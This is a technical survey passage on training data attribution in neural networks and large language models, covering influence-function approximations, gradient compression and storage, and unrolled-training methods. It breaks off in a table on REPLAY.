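The DataInf paper compares its method with the exact damped, layer-by-layer formula on RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on four classification tasks. On one of the tasks, at rank 1, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for gradient dot products and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4, as expected from the theory. LiSSA ran for only 10 iterations, so its result is weak evidence of how a properly converged solver would perform.

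On another task, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds. LiSSA took 70 seconds, and the exact formula took 11,279 seconds, a little over three hours.

DataInf also did well at a more practical task. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on ten types of maths word problem, with 90 training examples of each type. They then measured what share of the 90 top-ranked examples for a test problem were of the same type as that problem. It was 26% for gradient dot products and over 99% for DataInf. One strong direction common to all the gradients may have dominated the dot products, and DataInf can remove a single direction. But sorting examples by type is much easier than predicting how the model would behave if it were trained without them.

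### Which approximation loses the most accuracy

EK-FAC scores combine errors from using the Gauss-Newton matrix, from ignoring curvature between layers, and from the Kronecker eigenvectors. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) separated these errors by using networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and calculated influence scores with five matrices, from the exact Hessian down to K-FAC.

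Each matrix was evaluated by its linear datamodeling score and an approximation error. The error measures how far a training gradient moves when multiplied by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian. Each setting required retraining about 5,000 networks, with 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

More accurate matrices consistently gave better scores. The exact Hessian did as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly better. The Gauss-Newton blocks for single layers came next, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table divides the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC into steps for a network with eight layers. In each cell, the first number is the step's share of the added approximation error, and the second is its share of the lost datamodeling score.

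| Approximation step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Ignore curvature between layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Use Kronecker eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| Drop the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

Dropping the eigenvalue correction was the largest source of approximation error in most settings. It accounted for between 18% and 46% of the measured loss in influence quality across all the training lengths, depths and widths. The paper's own breakdown therefore doesn't support the claim in its abstract that this step caused most of that loss.

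The two measures often give different results. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix added only 4% of the error but caused 72% of the loss in score. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for 8% of the error and 47% of the loss in score, although the five methods were closer together by then. Hong and colleagues cite theory that supports ignoring this curvature when a model has many output classes, as language models do, but it covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation.

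In a much larger experiment in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues found almost no benefit from the eigenvalue correction. They tested it on a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical constructions, they measured what share of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the construction. EK-FAC averaged 56.1% and K-FAC 55.9%. With less damping, the figures were 55.4% and 55.0%, so changing the damping made more difference than the correction. In a smaller check, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. They judged that the correction wasn't worth another pass over the data, and used plain K-FAC in their main experiments.

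The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded only directions with curvature below 0.0001, so an eigenvalue that was too small could inflate a score enormously. Sindlinger and colleagues used damping, compressed the gradients with random projections and scaled them all to the same length. They also tested whether the top sentences were of the right kind, a test that may depend less on exact scores than predicting the results of retraining does.

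Damping alone probably isn't the explanation. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) also used damping, and in its retraining tests on GPT-2, EK-FAC did better than K-FAC and the other methods that scale to billions of parameters. The evidence so far favours running EK-FAC's extra pass when the scores have to predict the results of retraining. K-FAC may be enough for finding relevant sentences.

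Heo, Rosser and Kim also worked on the misaligned eigenvectors, the error that remains after the correction. They keep a large set of EK-FAC's directions and use the training gradients to find better axes among them. They tested this as a way to compress stored gradients, using language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver

EK-FAC's answer has a fixed error that more computation can't reduce. LiSSA's answer keeps improving with more steps, but it may need thousands. ASTRA, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, combines the two by using EK-FAC to rescale each step of the iteration:

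$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G + \lambda I)\,s_k - q\big]$$

Here $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation and $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping. The term in square brackets is the remaining error in the linear system, computed with the real Gauss-Newton matrix on a small batch of data. An inaccurate $P$ slows the iteration but doesn't change the solution it approaches. This technique, called preconditioning, is standard in optimisation.

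In the earlier case with curvatures 1 and 0.001, plain iteration with a step size of 0.9 needed 3,328 steps to come within 5% in the flat direction. If EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 0.8 and 0.0015, errors of 20% and 50%, dividing by these estimates changes the curvatures to 1.25 and 0.67. With the same step size, each step then multiplies the remaining error by −0.125 in the steep direction and 0.4 in the flat one, so four steps are enough to come within 5%. With a step size of 1, equal damping and a starting point of zero, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and every later step improves on it.

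ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. It was also easier to tune, and a step size of 0.01 worked for all four datasets in the convergence tests.

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on small regression and image networks and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For GPT-2, they measured the true effects using 1,000 fine-tuned models. ASTRA's linear datamodeling score was higher than EK-FAC's in almost all settings, typically around 0.5. Ensembling, which averages the influence scores from several models trained with different random seeds, often raised ASTRA's score to 0.6.

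The gain was largest for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network for classifying images. Ensembled ASTRA scored 0.6 on it, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, and EK-FAC assumes that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics everywhere. ASTRA's iteration removes the resulting error. Ensembling also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC, because averaging over seeds reduces the noise from individual training runs but can't remove an error that every model's scores share. Ensembling multiplies the computation, though, since each model needs its own training run and EK-FAC fit.

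Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the flat directions. To test this, they sorted EK-FAC's eigenvectors by curvature on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with a small damping of 0.0001. They formed five nested sets of eigenvectors, from those with curvature above 0.1 to those with curvature above 0.00001. As the solvers ran, the researchers projected the current solution onto each set and computed the datamodeling score from that projection alone.

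Keeping only the steep directions lowered the score substantially, and adding each flatter group raised it. With ASTRA, the flat directions lagged behind the steep ones much less than with plain iteration. The test used small networks, though, and the sorting relied on EK-FAC's eigenvectors, which only approximate the true ones.

ASTRA requires a few hundred more matrix-vector products per query than EK-FAC, which is little work compared with computing the gradients for a whole training set.

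## Computing and storing a gradient for every training example

EK-FAC makes the inverse product $s = H^{-1}q$ easy to compute, but scoring the training data still requires a gradient for every example. Engineers can recompute these gradients for each batch of queries, or compute them once and store them. For a large model, either option takes an enormous amount of compute or storage.

### What the pass and the store cost

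Computing the gradients takes a forward and a backward pass over every example, about as much work as one epoch of training (one run through the data). According to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), this often costs more than $1 million for the pretraining data of a large language model. Memory is also a problem, because attribution needs a separate gradient for each example, while training needs only the average over a batch. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes 32 GB at 4 bytes per entry.

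Storing the gradients at 2 bytes per entry halves that to 16 GB per example. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, worked with a fine-tuning dataset of 3.8 million examples. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a store for that many examples would take

$$16 \text{ GB} \times 3.8 \text{ million} = 60.8 \text{ petabytes}$$

Choe and colleagues estimate that cloud storage costs about $0.03 per terabyte per hour, so this store would cost about $16 million a year. Li and colleagues' server read stored gradients at roughly 3 GB per second, and at that speed reading the whole store once would take about 230 days. Grosse and colleagues ruled out saving full gradients because loading them from disk is slower than recomputing them.

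### Filtering candidates and batching queries

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the work without storing gradients. One was to filter the corpus before computing any gradients. They used TF-IDF, which scores each training sequence by the tokens it shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight, and kept the top 10,000 sequences. This takes very little computation, but it discards sequences that are related to the query only in meaning. For the shutdown query, the unfiltered search found the scene with Hal, while the top sequence in the filtered search was an argument between the brain, bowels and other body parts of someone with a chronic illness. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference between their top sequences may come from the filter instead of the model.

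The other way was query batching. A training example's gradient is the same for every query, so one pass over the corpus can serve many queries if their vectors $s$ all fit in memory. Only a handful fit at full size, so Grosse and colleagues arranged each layer's part of $s$ as a matrix and approximated it with a rank-32 matrix, a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For the GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this takes 122,880 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The compression hardly changed the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model, and it let hundreds of queries share a pass.

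Each new batch of queries needs another pass, and even one pass over the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute for the team. They searched only a fraction of it and think they probably missed some sequences more influential than the ones they found. In a scan of 5 million sequences, the highest scores followed a power law for most queries, and with such a heavy tail, a larger search is likely to find higher scores.

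### Random projection

A store becomes practical if each gradient shrinks to a few thousand numbers. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, shrinks gradients by random projection. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which has $k$ rows and one column per parameter, and keeps the $k$ results. With the query's gradient projected in the same way, the influence score becomes

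$$(Pq)^\top \big(P H P^\top\big)^{-1} (P g_z)$$

The curvature matrix in the middle now has only $k$ rows and columns, so it is small enough to invert directly.

A small example shows why random numbers preserve dot products. The gradients (3, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0) have a dot product of 6. If we apply the random signs (+, +, −, +) to the entries of each gradient and add them up, we get 2 and 3, whose product is 6. The signs (+, −, +, +) give 4 and 1, whose product is 4, so the average of the two estimates is 5. The average over all possible signs is exactly 6, so using more rows in $P$ generally brings the estimate closer to the true dot product.

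The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection to $k$ dimensions nearly preserves the distances between $n$ gradients if $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraSS* that the lemma doesn't fully justify the projected influence score, which has an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients.

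If $k$ is too small, an example's real influence can become hard to distinguish from its apparent influence on unrelated data. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ multiplies an example's influence on itself by about $k/d$ and its influence on unrelated data by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is 1% of $d$, the first keeps 1% of its size and the second keeps 10%. In Hu and colleagues' retraining tests, raising $k$ from 2,048 to 8,192 improved TRAK's linear datamodeling score from 0.42 to 0.48 for a small image network and from 0.29 to 0.40 for a network that generates music.

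The projection matrix $P$ grows with $k$. For a model with 300 million parameters and $k = 1{,}024$, it would take more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues' software generates it in blocks on the GPU. The running time still grows with $k$. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) shows this by comparing the method with structured projections whose running time stays constant. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU.

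### Projecting both sides of a layer

LoGra, Choe and colleagues' own method, never forms the full gradient or the full projection matrix. Like K-FAC, it works with the activations $a_t$ and the back-propagated gradient $\delta_t$ of each token $t$. It projects these two vectors separately, multiplies the short results and adds them up over the tokens:

$$P_{\text{out}} \Big(\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top\Big) P_{\text{in}}^\top = \sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\, \delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}\, a_t)^\top$$

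For the GPT-2 layer, projecting the 768 activations and the 3,072 back-propagated gradients down to 64 numbers each reduces the layer's gradient to a 64-by-64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers. This takes two projection matrices with about 246,000 entries in total, whereas a single matrix that projects the full gradient to 4,096 numbers would have 9.7 billion. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a projection to about 4,000 dimensions, Choe and colleagues estimate that the smaller projection matrices take 1 GB to store, compared with 128 terabytes for projecting the full gradient directly.

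The method is also easy to add to existing training code. Engineers insert a small matrix of zeros between the two projections and run it alongside the original layer. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged, and the gradient with respect to this small matrix is exactly the projected gradient.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU to score this dataset for 256 queries, because it recomputes the training gradients for every small batch of queries. LoGra scored pairs of queries and training examples about 6,500 times faster, which reduces the scoring time to under two hours. However, LoGra must first build a 3.5-terabyte store, which takes about 59 hours at the speed they measured. Including that time, LoGra is about 185 times faster for the first 256 queries.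 The comparison ran EK-FAC with only four queries at a time, but compressing the query gradients could let hundreds share one pass. The gap would then be much smaller for a single large batch, so the store is more useful when new queries keep arriving.

To check accuracy, the team retrained small image classifiers and GPT-2 up to 1,800 times. They computed linear datamodeling scores and measured how much the model's output changed when they removed the top-ranked examples. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than plain gradient dot products. It also beat TRAK on the image classifiers, the only models they tested both on.

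In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used two-sided projection to trace an 8-billion-parameter model's predictions across its complete pretraining corpus, all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of the web dataset C4. Their method, TrackStar, stored 65,536 numbers per passage, for a total of 87 terabytes. At Choe and colleagues' price, that much storage costs about $23,000 a year. Full gradients at 2 bytes per entry would have taken 5.8 exabytes. The model had trained on C4 for two epochs, so computing the gradients took roughly half as much computation as training it.

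TrackStar also changes the score. Before projecting, it divides each parameter's gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software has already recorded. It then scales every projected gradient to the same magnitude so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

Chang and colleagues couldn't retrain the model to check the scores, so they used a tail-patch test. They took one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the traced answer rose. Passages retrieved by TrackStar raised it more than those from an ordinary text search. But the test measures the effect of one more step at the end of training, not of never having seen the passage. Accuracy had nearly stopped improving at 65,536 numbers per gradient for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter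 model when the team reached its storage limit.

### Sparse projection

Hu and colleagues' GraSS reduces the computation needed to compress a gradient by ignoring most of it. For a linear layer, the FactGraSS version randomly selects some activations and back-propagated gradients and multiplies only those together. In the GPT-2 layer, selecting 128 of each gives 16,384 products. FactGraSS then gives each product a random sign and adds it to one of 4,096 running totals, whereas a dense projection would use every product in every total.

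In retraining tests on GPT-2, FactGraSS and LoGra had almost the same linear datamodeling score (0.236 and 0.234), but FactGraSS compressed the gradients in 6 seconds, while LoGra took 22. Keeping a random 64-by-64 selection of entries, with no projection, scored 0.239. Random selection did much worse on the music network, where it scored 0.15, compared with 0.40 for TRAK's projection and 0.34 for GraSS. Hu and colleagues say the success of random selection still needs a theoretical explanation.

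On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, FactGraSS compressed gradients about 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but building the whole gradient store was only 15% to 18% faster, because most of the time goes to the forward and backward passes, which faster compression doesn't shorten.

### LoRIF

Li and colleagues' LoRIF addresses two problems that get worse as the projected gradient gets larger. The first is the time it takes to read the stored gradients. On the smallest GPT-2, with 233,000 training examples, LoGra took 211 seconds to answer a batch of queries and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. The second is the size of the projected curvature matrix, which grows with the square of the number of values kept per layer. Keeping one value for every 16 parameters of the GPT-2 layer gives 147,456 values and a matrix that takes up 87 GB.

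To save storage, LoRIF treats each layer's projected gradient as a matrix and keeps only its best rank-one approximation, a column $u$ times a row $v^\top$. A 384-by-96 matrix takes 480 numbers instead of 36,864. The dot product of two such approximations is $(u^\top u')(v^\top v')$, so the software never has to rebuild the matrices. LoRIF can use a higher rank, which takes more space but approximates the gradient more accurately.

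To shrink the curvature matrix, LoRIF keeps only its $r$ steepest directions $e_i$, with curvatures $\sigma_i$, and treats the curvature in all the others as zero. With damping $\lambda$, and with $q$ and $g_z$ now standing for the projected gradients, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[ q^\top g_z - \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i + \lambda}\,(e_i^\top q)(e_i^\top g_z) \right]$$

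This is a dot product with a correction in the steep directions. For $r = 4{,}096$, storing the directions for the GPT-2 layer takes 2.4 GB instead of 87 GB.

Arnoldi iteration also finds the steepest directions but discards the rest, whereas LoRIF keeps the flat directions and gives them all the same weight, $1/\lambda$. In the toy case with curvatures 10 and 0.1, discarding the flat direction reversed the ranking of examples A and B. With a damping of 0.1, the exact scores are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. LoRIF's formula with one steep direction gives 1.20 and 0.30, which overestimates A's score but ranks the two examples correctly.

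For GPT-2 and 1,000 queries, the two changes together cut the time for a batch from 211 seconds to 7 with the projection size fixed. At that size, rank-one storage alone lowered the linear datamodeling score from 0.31 to 0.19, so LoRIF starts from a larger projection to recover the accuracy. The table compares settings with similar storage or similar accuracy. To get the scores, Li and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on 100 random halves of the data, five times each. Store sizes are in GiB, a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

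| Method | Values kept before rank reduction | Datamodeling score | Store (GiB) | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 1 per 64 parameters | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 1 per 16 | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 1 per 256 | 0.21 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1 per 16 | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| LoGra | 1 per 1,024 | 0.14 | 36 | 16 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1 per 256 | 0.14 | 4 | 3 seconds |
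| EK-FAC | all | 0.39 | 2 (curvature only) | 20 hours |

At equal accuracy, LoRIF's store is about nine times smaller than LoGra's, and its queries run two to six times faster. Neither method reaches EK-FAC's score. Most of LoRIF's loss of accuracy comes from the rank reduction rather than the truncated curvature. When Li and colleagues kept the larger projection at full rank and truncated only the curvature, the score was 0.388, but the store grew to 2,298 GiB. A rank-one approximation captures 30% to 38% of the squared size of GPT-2's projected gradients.

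They also ran a small leave-one-out test with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 of them one at a time and used 50 pairs of runs for each removal to average out the noise. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF's scores and 0.36 for LoGra's.

The largest experiment used Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. For 1,000 queries, LoGra needed 1,815 GiB of storage and 1,088 seconds, while LoRIF needed 334 GiB and 222 seconds. Retraining was infeasible, so Li and colleagues used a version of the tail-patch test that takes one training step on all the top examples together. LoRIF's examples raised the probability of the traced answer by 0.26%, and LoGra's raised it by 0.18%. On GPT-2, the tail-patch results had closely tracked the datamodeling scores for all the gradient methods.

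LoRIF took about 185 hours on two H200 GPUs to compute and compress the gradients for Apertus-70B before answering any query, even with every example cut to 512 tokens. LoGra took 180 hours.

### EOGP

Random projection treats all directions alike, although some matter more for influence scores than others. Choosing those directions is difficult because engineers build the store before they know the queries. Heo, Rosser and Kim work out which $k$ numbers are best to keep in that situation, and their method, EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection), approximates that choice.

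Their analysis starts by splitting the inverse curvature evenly between the two gradients. With $H_\lambda$ for the damped curvature matrix,

$$q^\top H_\lambda^{-1} g_z = \tilde q^\top \tilde t_z, \qquad \tilde q = H_\lambda^{-1/2} q, \quad \tilde t_z = H_\lambda^{-1/2} g_z$$

The influence score is now a plain dot product of two "half-whitened" gradients. If the store keeps only part of $\tilde t_z$, the largest error for any query with $\tilde q$ of length 1 is the length of the discarded remainder, reached when $\tilde q$ points along it. The best linear compression to $k$ numbers therefore minimizes the average squared length of the remainders. Principal component analysis (PCA) achieves this minimum by keeping the $k$ directions in which the half-whitened gradients are largest on average.

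The result depends on that measure, which averages over the training examples and allows for the worst query. It doesn't guarantee the best scores for any particular query, and the scores can still be badly wrong for a query that depends mostly on discarded directions.

PCA on full gradients is impossible for a large model, so Heo, Rosser and Kim approximate it in two stages. They first use EK-FAC to choose 262,144 candidate directions for each weight matrix. If the training gradients match the model's curvature, their average squared size after half-whitening is $\sigma/(\sigma + \lambda)$ along a direction with curvature $\sigma$. This grows with $\sigma$, so they keep the directions with the highest curvature. They then project the gradients of about 10,000 training examples onto these candidates and use PCA to find the best 2,048 combinations. The second stage also corrects some of the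 misalignment in EK-FAC's eigenvectors.

The last step keeps only the sign of each number, plus one average size for each weight matrix. The values (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, −0.5) become the signs (+, −, +, −) and the size 0.5. For a query with the values (2, 1, 1, −1), the exact dot product is 2.1 and the one-bit version gives 1.5. Each number is much less precise, but the same space holds 16 times as many numbers as it would at 16 bits each.

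The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, has 448 weight matrices. The compressed gradient for each matrix takes 258 bytes (2,048 bits for the signs and 2 bytes for the size), or about 116 KB per training example. The full gradient takes 62.4 GB, about 540,000 times as much. For 3.8 million examples, the compressed gradients would take about 439 GB, and the PCA matrices that all the examples share take another 481 GB. With 100 million examples, the shared matrices would add only about 4% to the storage for the compressed gradients. Building the store takes about a quarter of a second per example on one B200 GPU, or 11 days for 3.8 million examples.

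The retraining tests used GPT-2 and 100 random halves of a small Wikipedia dataset. With 96 KB per example, EOGP had a higher linear datamodeling score than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its score came close to that of K-FAC with full gradients, which take 162 MB per example. Heo, Rosser and Kim also removed each method's 50 to 300 top-ranked examples and retrained with five random seeds. Removing EOGP's top-ranked examples hurt the model's predictions more than removing those of the other compression methods.

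One-bit storage doesn't suit every method. At 96 KB per example on GPT-2, EOGP's one-bit scores had a typical correlation of 0.92 with its own 16-bit scores. For LoGra with random projection, the correlation was 0.09.

For the OLMo 2 models (1 billion to 32 billion parameters), the team measured only how well each method's ranking of 1,000 training examples agreed with EK-FAC's. EOGP agreed best at equal storage. It also beat versions of LoGra and GraSS that used the same EK-FAC curvature, so its advantage doesn't come simply from using that curvature.

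Agreement with EK-FAC is only a proxy for agreement with retraining. Heo, Rosser and Kim compared the two measures on GPT-2 for 28 combinations of method and storage. The datamodeling score, which measures agreement with retraining, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with agreement with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples and 0.84 with agreement on the whole ranking. These results support using the proxy to compare compression methods, but they come from one small model. A method that reproduced EK-FAC's ranking perfectly would also reproduce its errors, and EK-FAC itself scored only 0.39 in Li and colleagues' retraining test. A more accurate method, such as ASTRA, would get a lower score wherever it disagreed with EK-FAC.

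### Shortening the backward pass

Each gradient must be computed before it can be compressed. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used rank-one storage to look for fine-tuning examples that make a model less safe, and found that the backward pass was the largest remaining bottleneck. They dropped the curvature correction and ran the backward pass only through the last four blocks of the network. Embedding all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset then took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

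They chose four blocks by testing whether the gradients could predict which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. Random guessing scores 0.5 on their measure. Gradients from two blocks scored 0.65 and from four 0.68, while using six or eight added little. This was enough for their purpose of ranking examples and removing the worst 20%. The result gives weaker support for tracing individual predictions, because the earlier layers also carry much of the influence.

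In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) avoid computing gradients at query time by training an encoder to reproduce a slower method's rankings.

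## Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling is the other approach to the bi-level problem. It traces a small change in one example's weight through every training step to find how much the final parameters shift.

### The recursion

With example weights $w_i$ and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$$

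Changing $w_j$ affects $\theta_{t+1}$ in two ways. It scales example $j$'s gradient in this step, and it has already moved $\theta_t$ through the earlier steps. Differentiating with every weight at 1 gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dw_j} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dw_j} - \frac{\eta}{n}\, g_j(\theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at $\theta_t$ and $g_j(\theta_t)$ is the example's gradient there. The starting parameters don't depend on the weights, so the derivative starts at zero. Each step then adds a small push from the example and multiplies all the earlier pushes by $I - \eta H_t$. In steep directions this factor usually shrinks them quickly, and in flat directions it leaves them almost unchanged.

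In practice each step uses a small batch of data, so $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and example $j$ adds a term only when it is in the batch.

Second derivatives therefore return at every step. Running the recursion forwards would take a separate vector for each training example, with one entry per parameter and a Hessian-vector product at every step. As with the linear system, it is much better to start from the query. Let $v_T = q$ at the end of training, and work back to the first step with

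$$v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\, v_{t+1}$$

Step $t$ contributes $-\frac{\eta}{n} v_{t+1}^\top g_j(\theta_t)$ to the derivative of the query with respect to $w_j$. The vector $v_{t+1}$ is the same for every training example, so each step needs only one Hessian-vector product. Summing the contributions over all steps gives the metagradient, the gradient of the query with respect to all $n$ example weights.

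The backward pass uses the parameters from every training step in reverse order, so the simplest approach is to store them all. The popular optimiser Adam also keeps two running averages per parameter, so one saved state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 96 GB at 4 bytes per number. A run of 100,000 steps would fill 9.6 petabytes. When Bae and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, the largest model they knew of with an exact unrolled calculation had 300,000 parameters.

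### When the two routes agree

Suppose there is one parameter, with constant curvature $\sigma$, and the example's gradient $g$ is also constant. The recursion adds up to

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{dw_j} = -\frac{\eta g}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\sigma)^k = -\frac{g}{n}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^T}{\sigma}$$

If $\eta\sigma$ is between 0 and 2, the power goes to zero as $T$ grows and the result approaches $-g/(n\sigma)$, which is what implicit differentiation gives. The sum is the Neumann series again, with training steps in place of solver iterations.

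In real training the gradient changes as the parameters move, but the effect of early gradients fades. With the values 1, 2 and 6 again, a starting point of $\theta = 0$ and a step size of 0.5, the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to the weight on the 6 is 1 after one step, 1.25 after two, 1.125 after five and 1.009 after ten. It converges to 1, the slope that the influence function uses.

The two routes give different results if training stops early. In the toy case with curvatures 10 and 0.1, the influence scores are 1.2 for example A and 0.3 for example B. The table shows the unrolled scores with a step size of 0.1, assuming the gradients stay constant.

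| Training steps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.296 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.834 | 0.300 |
| 1,000 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

The steep direction converges in one step, so B's score doesn't change after that. Most of A's influence comes through the flat direction, where ten steps make very little progress. If training stopped after ten steps, the influence function would score A four times as high as B, although B affects that model slightly more.

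*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) used unrolling to find training examples worth removing. Its method saves the intermediate models and retraces the steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on random batches. The method needs neither a convex loss nor a fully trained model. Removing the examples it identified improved classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. For larger models, Hara and colleagues considered unrolling only the last epoch, which saves storage but misses an example's effects earlier in training.

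### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, replaces thousands of individual steps with a few segments. Within each segment, it treats the average Hessian, the example's average gradient and the step size as constant. For a segment with $K$ steps and a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the whole recursion reduces to two factors:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}}_{\text{effect added in this segment}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{e^{-\eta K\sigma}}_{\text{fraction of earlier effects that remains}}$$

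The first factor multiplies the example's gradient and replaces $1/\sigma$ in the influence function. The second factor matters when training has several stages. If $\eta K = 50$ in the second stage, only 0.7% of the first stage's effect remains at the end in a direction with curvature 0.1, compared with 95% in a direction with curvature 0.001.

With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary influence function with damping of $1/(\eta K)$, the same implicit damping that stopping an iterative solver early produces. Damping therefore not only improves numerical stability but also roughly accounts for how far training has progressed in flat directions.

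SOURCE approximates the curvature with EK-FAC, whose eigenvalues make the exponentials easy to compute. Wang and colleagues also applied ASTRA to SOURCE. SOURCE has to compute the curvature and the training gradients at every saved checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, so it needs these computations only once per segment.

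*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the 2024 conference version of Bae and colleagues' paper, reports the following linear datamodeling scores for a small network trained on FashionMNIST. The right-hand column averages the scores from ten training runs.

| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
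| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The size of the gap is surprising, because this network was trained close to convergence, where the two methods should roughly agree. Damping may explain part of the gap, since the influence functions used almost none ($10^{-8}$), while SOURCE has built-in damping.

Bae and colleagues then tested two situations that violate the assumptions of influence functions. To test unconverged models, they corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and trained for only three epochs. To test training in stages, they trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, continued on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and traced the final model's predictions to the first stage. They did the same with a larger image network, trained first on cartoons, photos and sketches and then on art paintings. SOURCE with a single run typically did better than the other methods with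 ten. Influence functions were at a disadvantage in the staged tests because they can't separate the stages and had to treat both datasets as one.

A test on linear regression supports the theory more directly. SOURCE clearly outperformed influence functions after a few epochs, and the gap narrowed as training continued. On CIFAR-10 with ten runs, though, another method had a higher datamodeling score than SOURCE.

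The main risk is in assuming that curvature and gradients stay constant within a segment. Bae and colleagues warn that both may change drastically during a large transformer's pretraining. Using more segments would help, but each one adds computation. The largest model in their experiments was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

### REPLAY: recomputing the states instead of storing them

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes the metagradient exactly. Its algorithm, REPLAY, can delete most of the states and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, because a deterministic training run restarted from any saved state reaches the same later states.

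Suppose a run has nine states, numbered 0 to 8. REPLAY keeps states 0, 3 and 6. It restarts from state 6 to recover 7 and 8, differentiates backwards through that part of the run, and deletes those states. Then it restarts from state 3 to recover 4 and 5, and so on. For a longer run, it divides each segment into smaller segments in the same way.

If REPLAY splits each segment into $k$ parts, a run of $T$ steps needs storage for about $k\log_k T$ states and repeats about $\log_k T$ full runs' worth of training steps. For about 1,000 steps, the choices include:

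| Parts per segment ($k$) | States stored at once | Training runs repeated |
|---|---|---|
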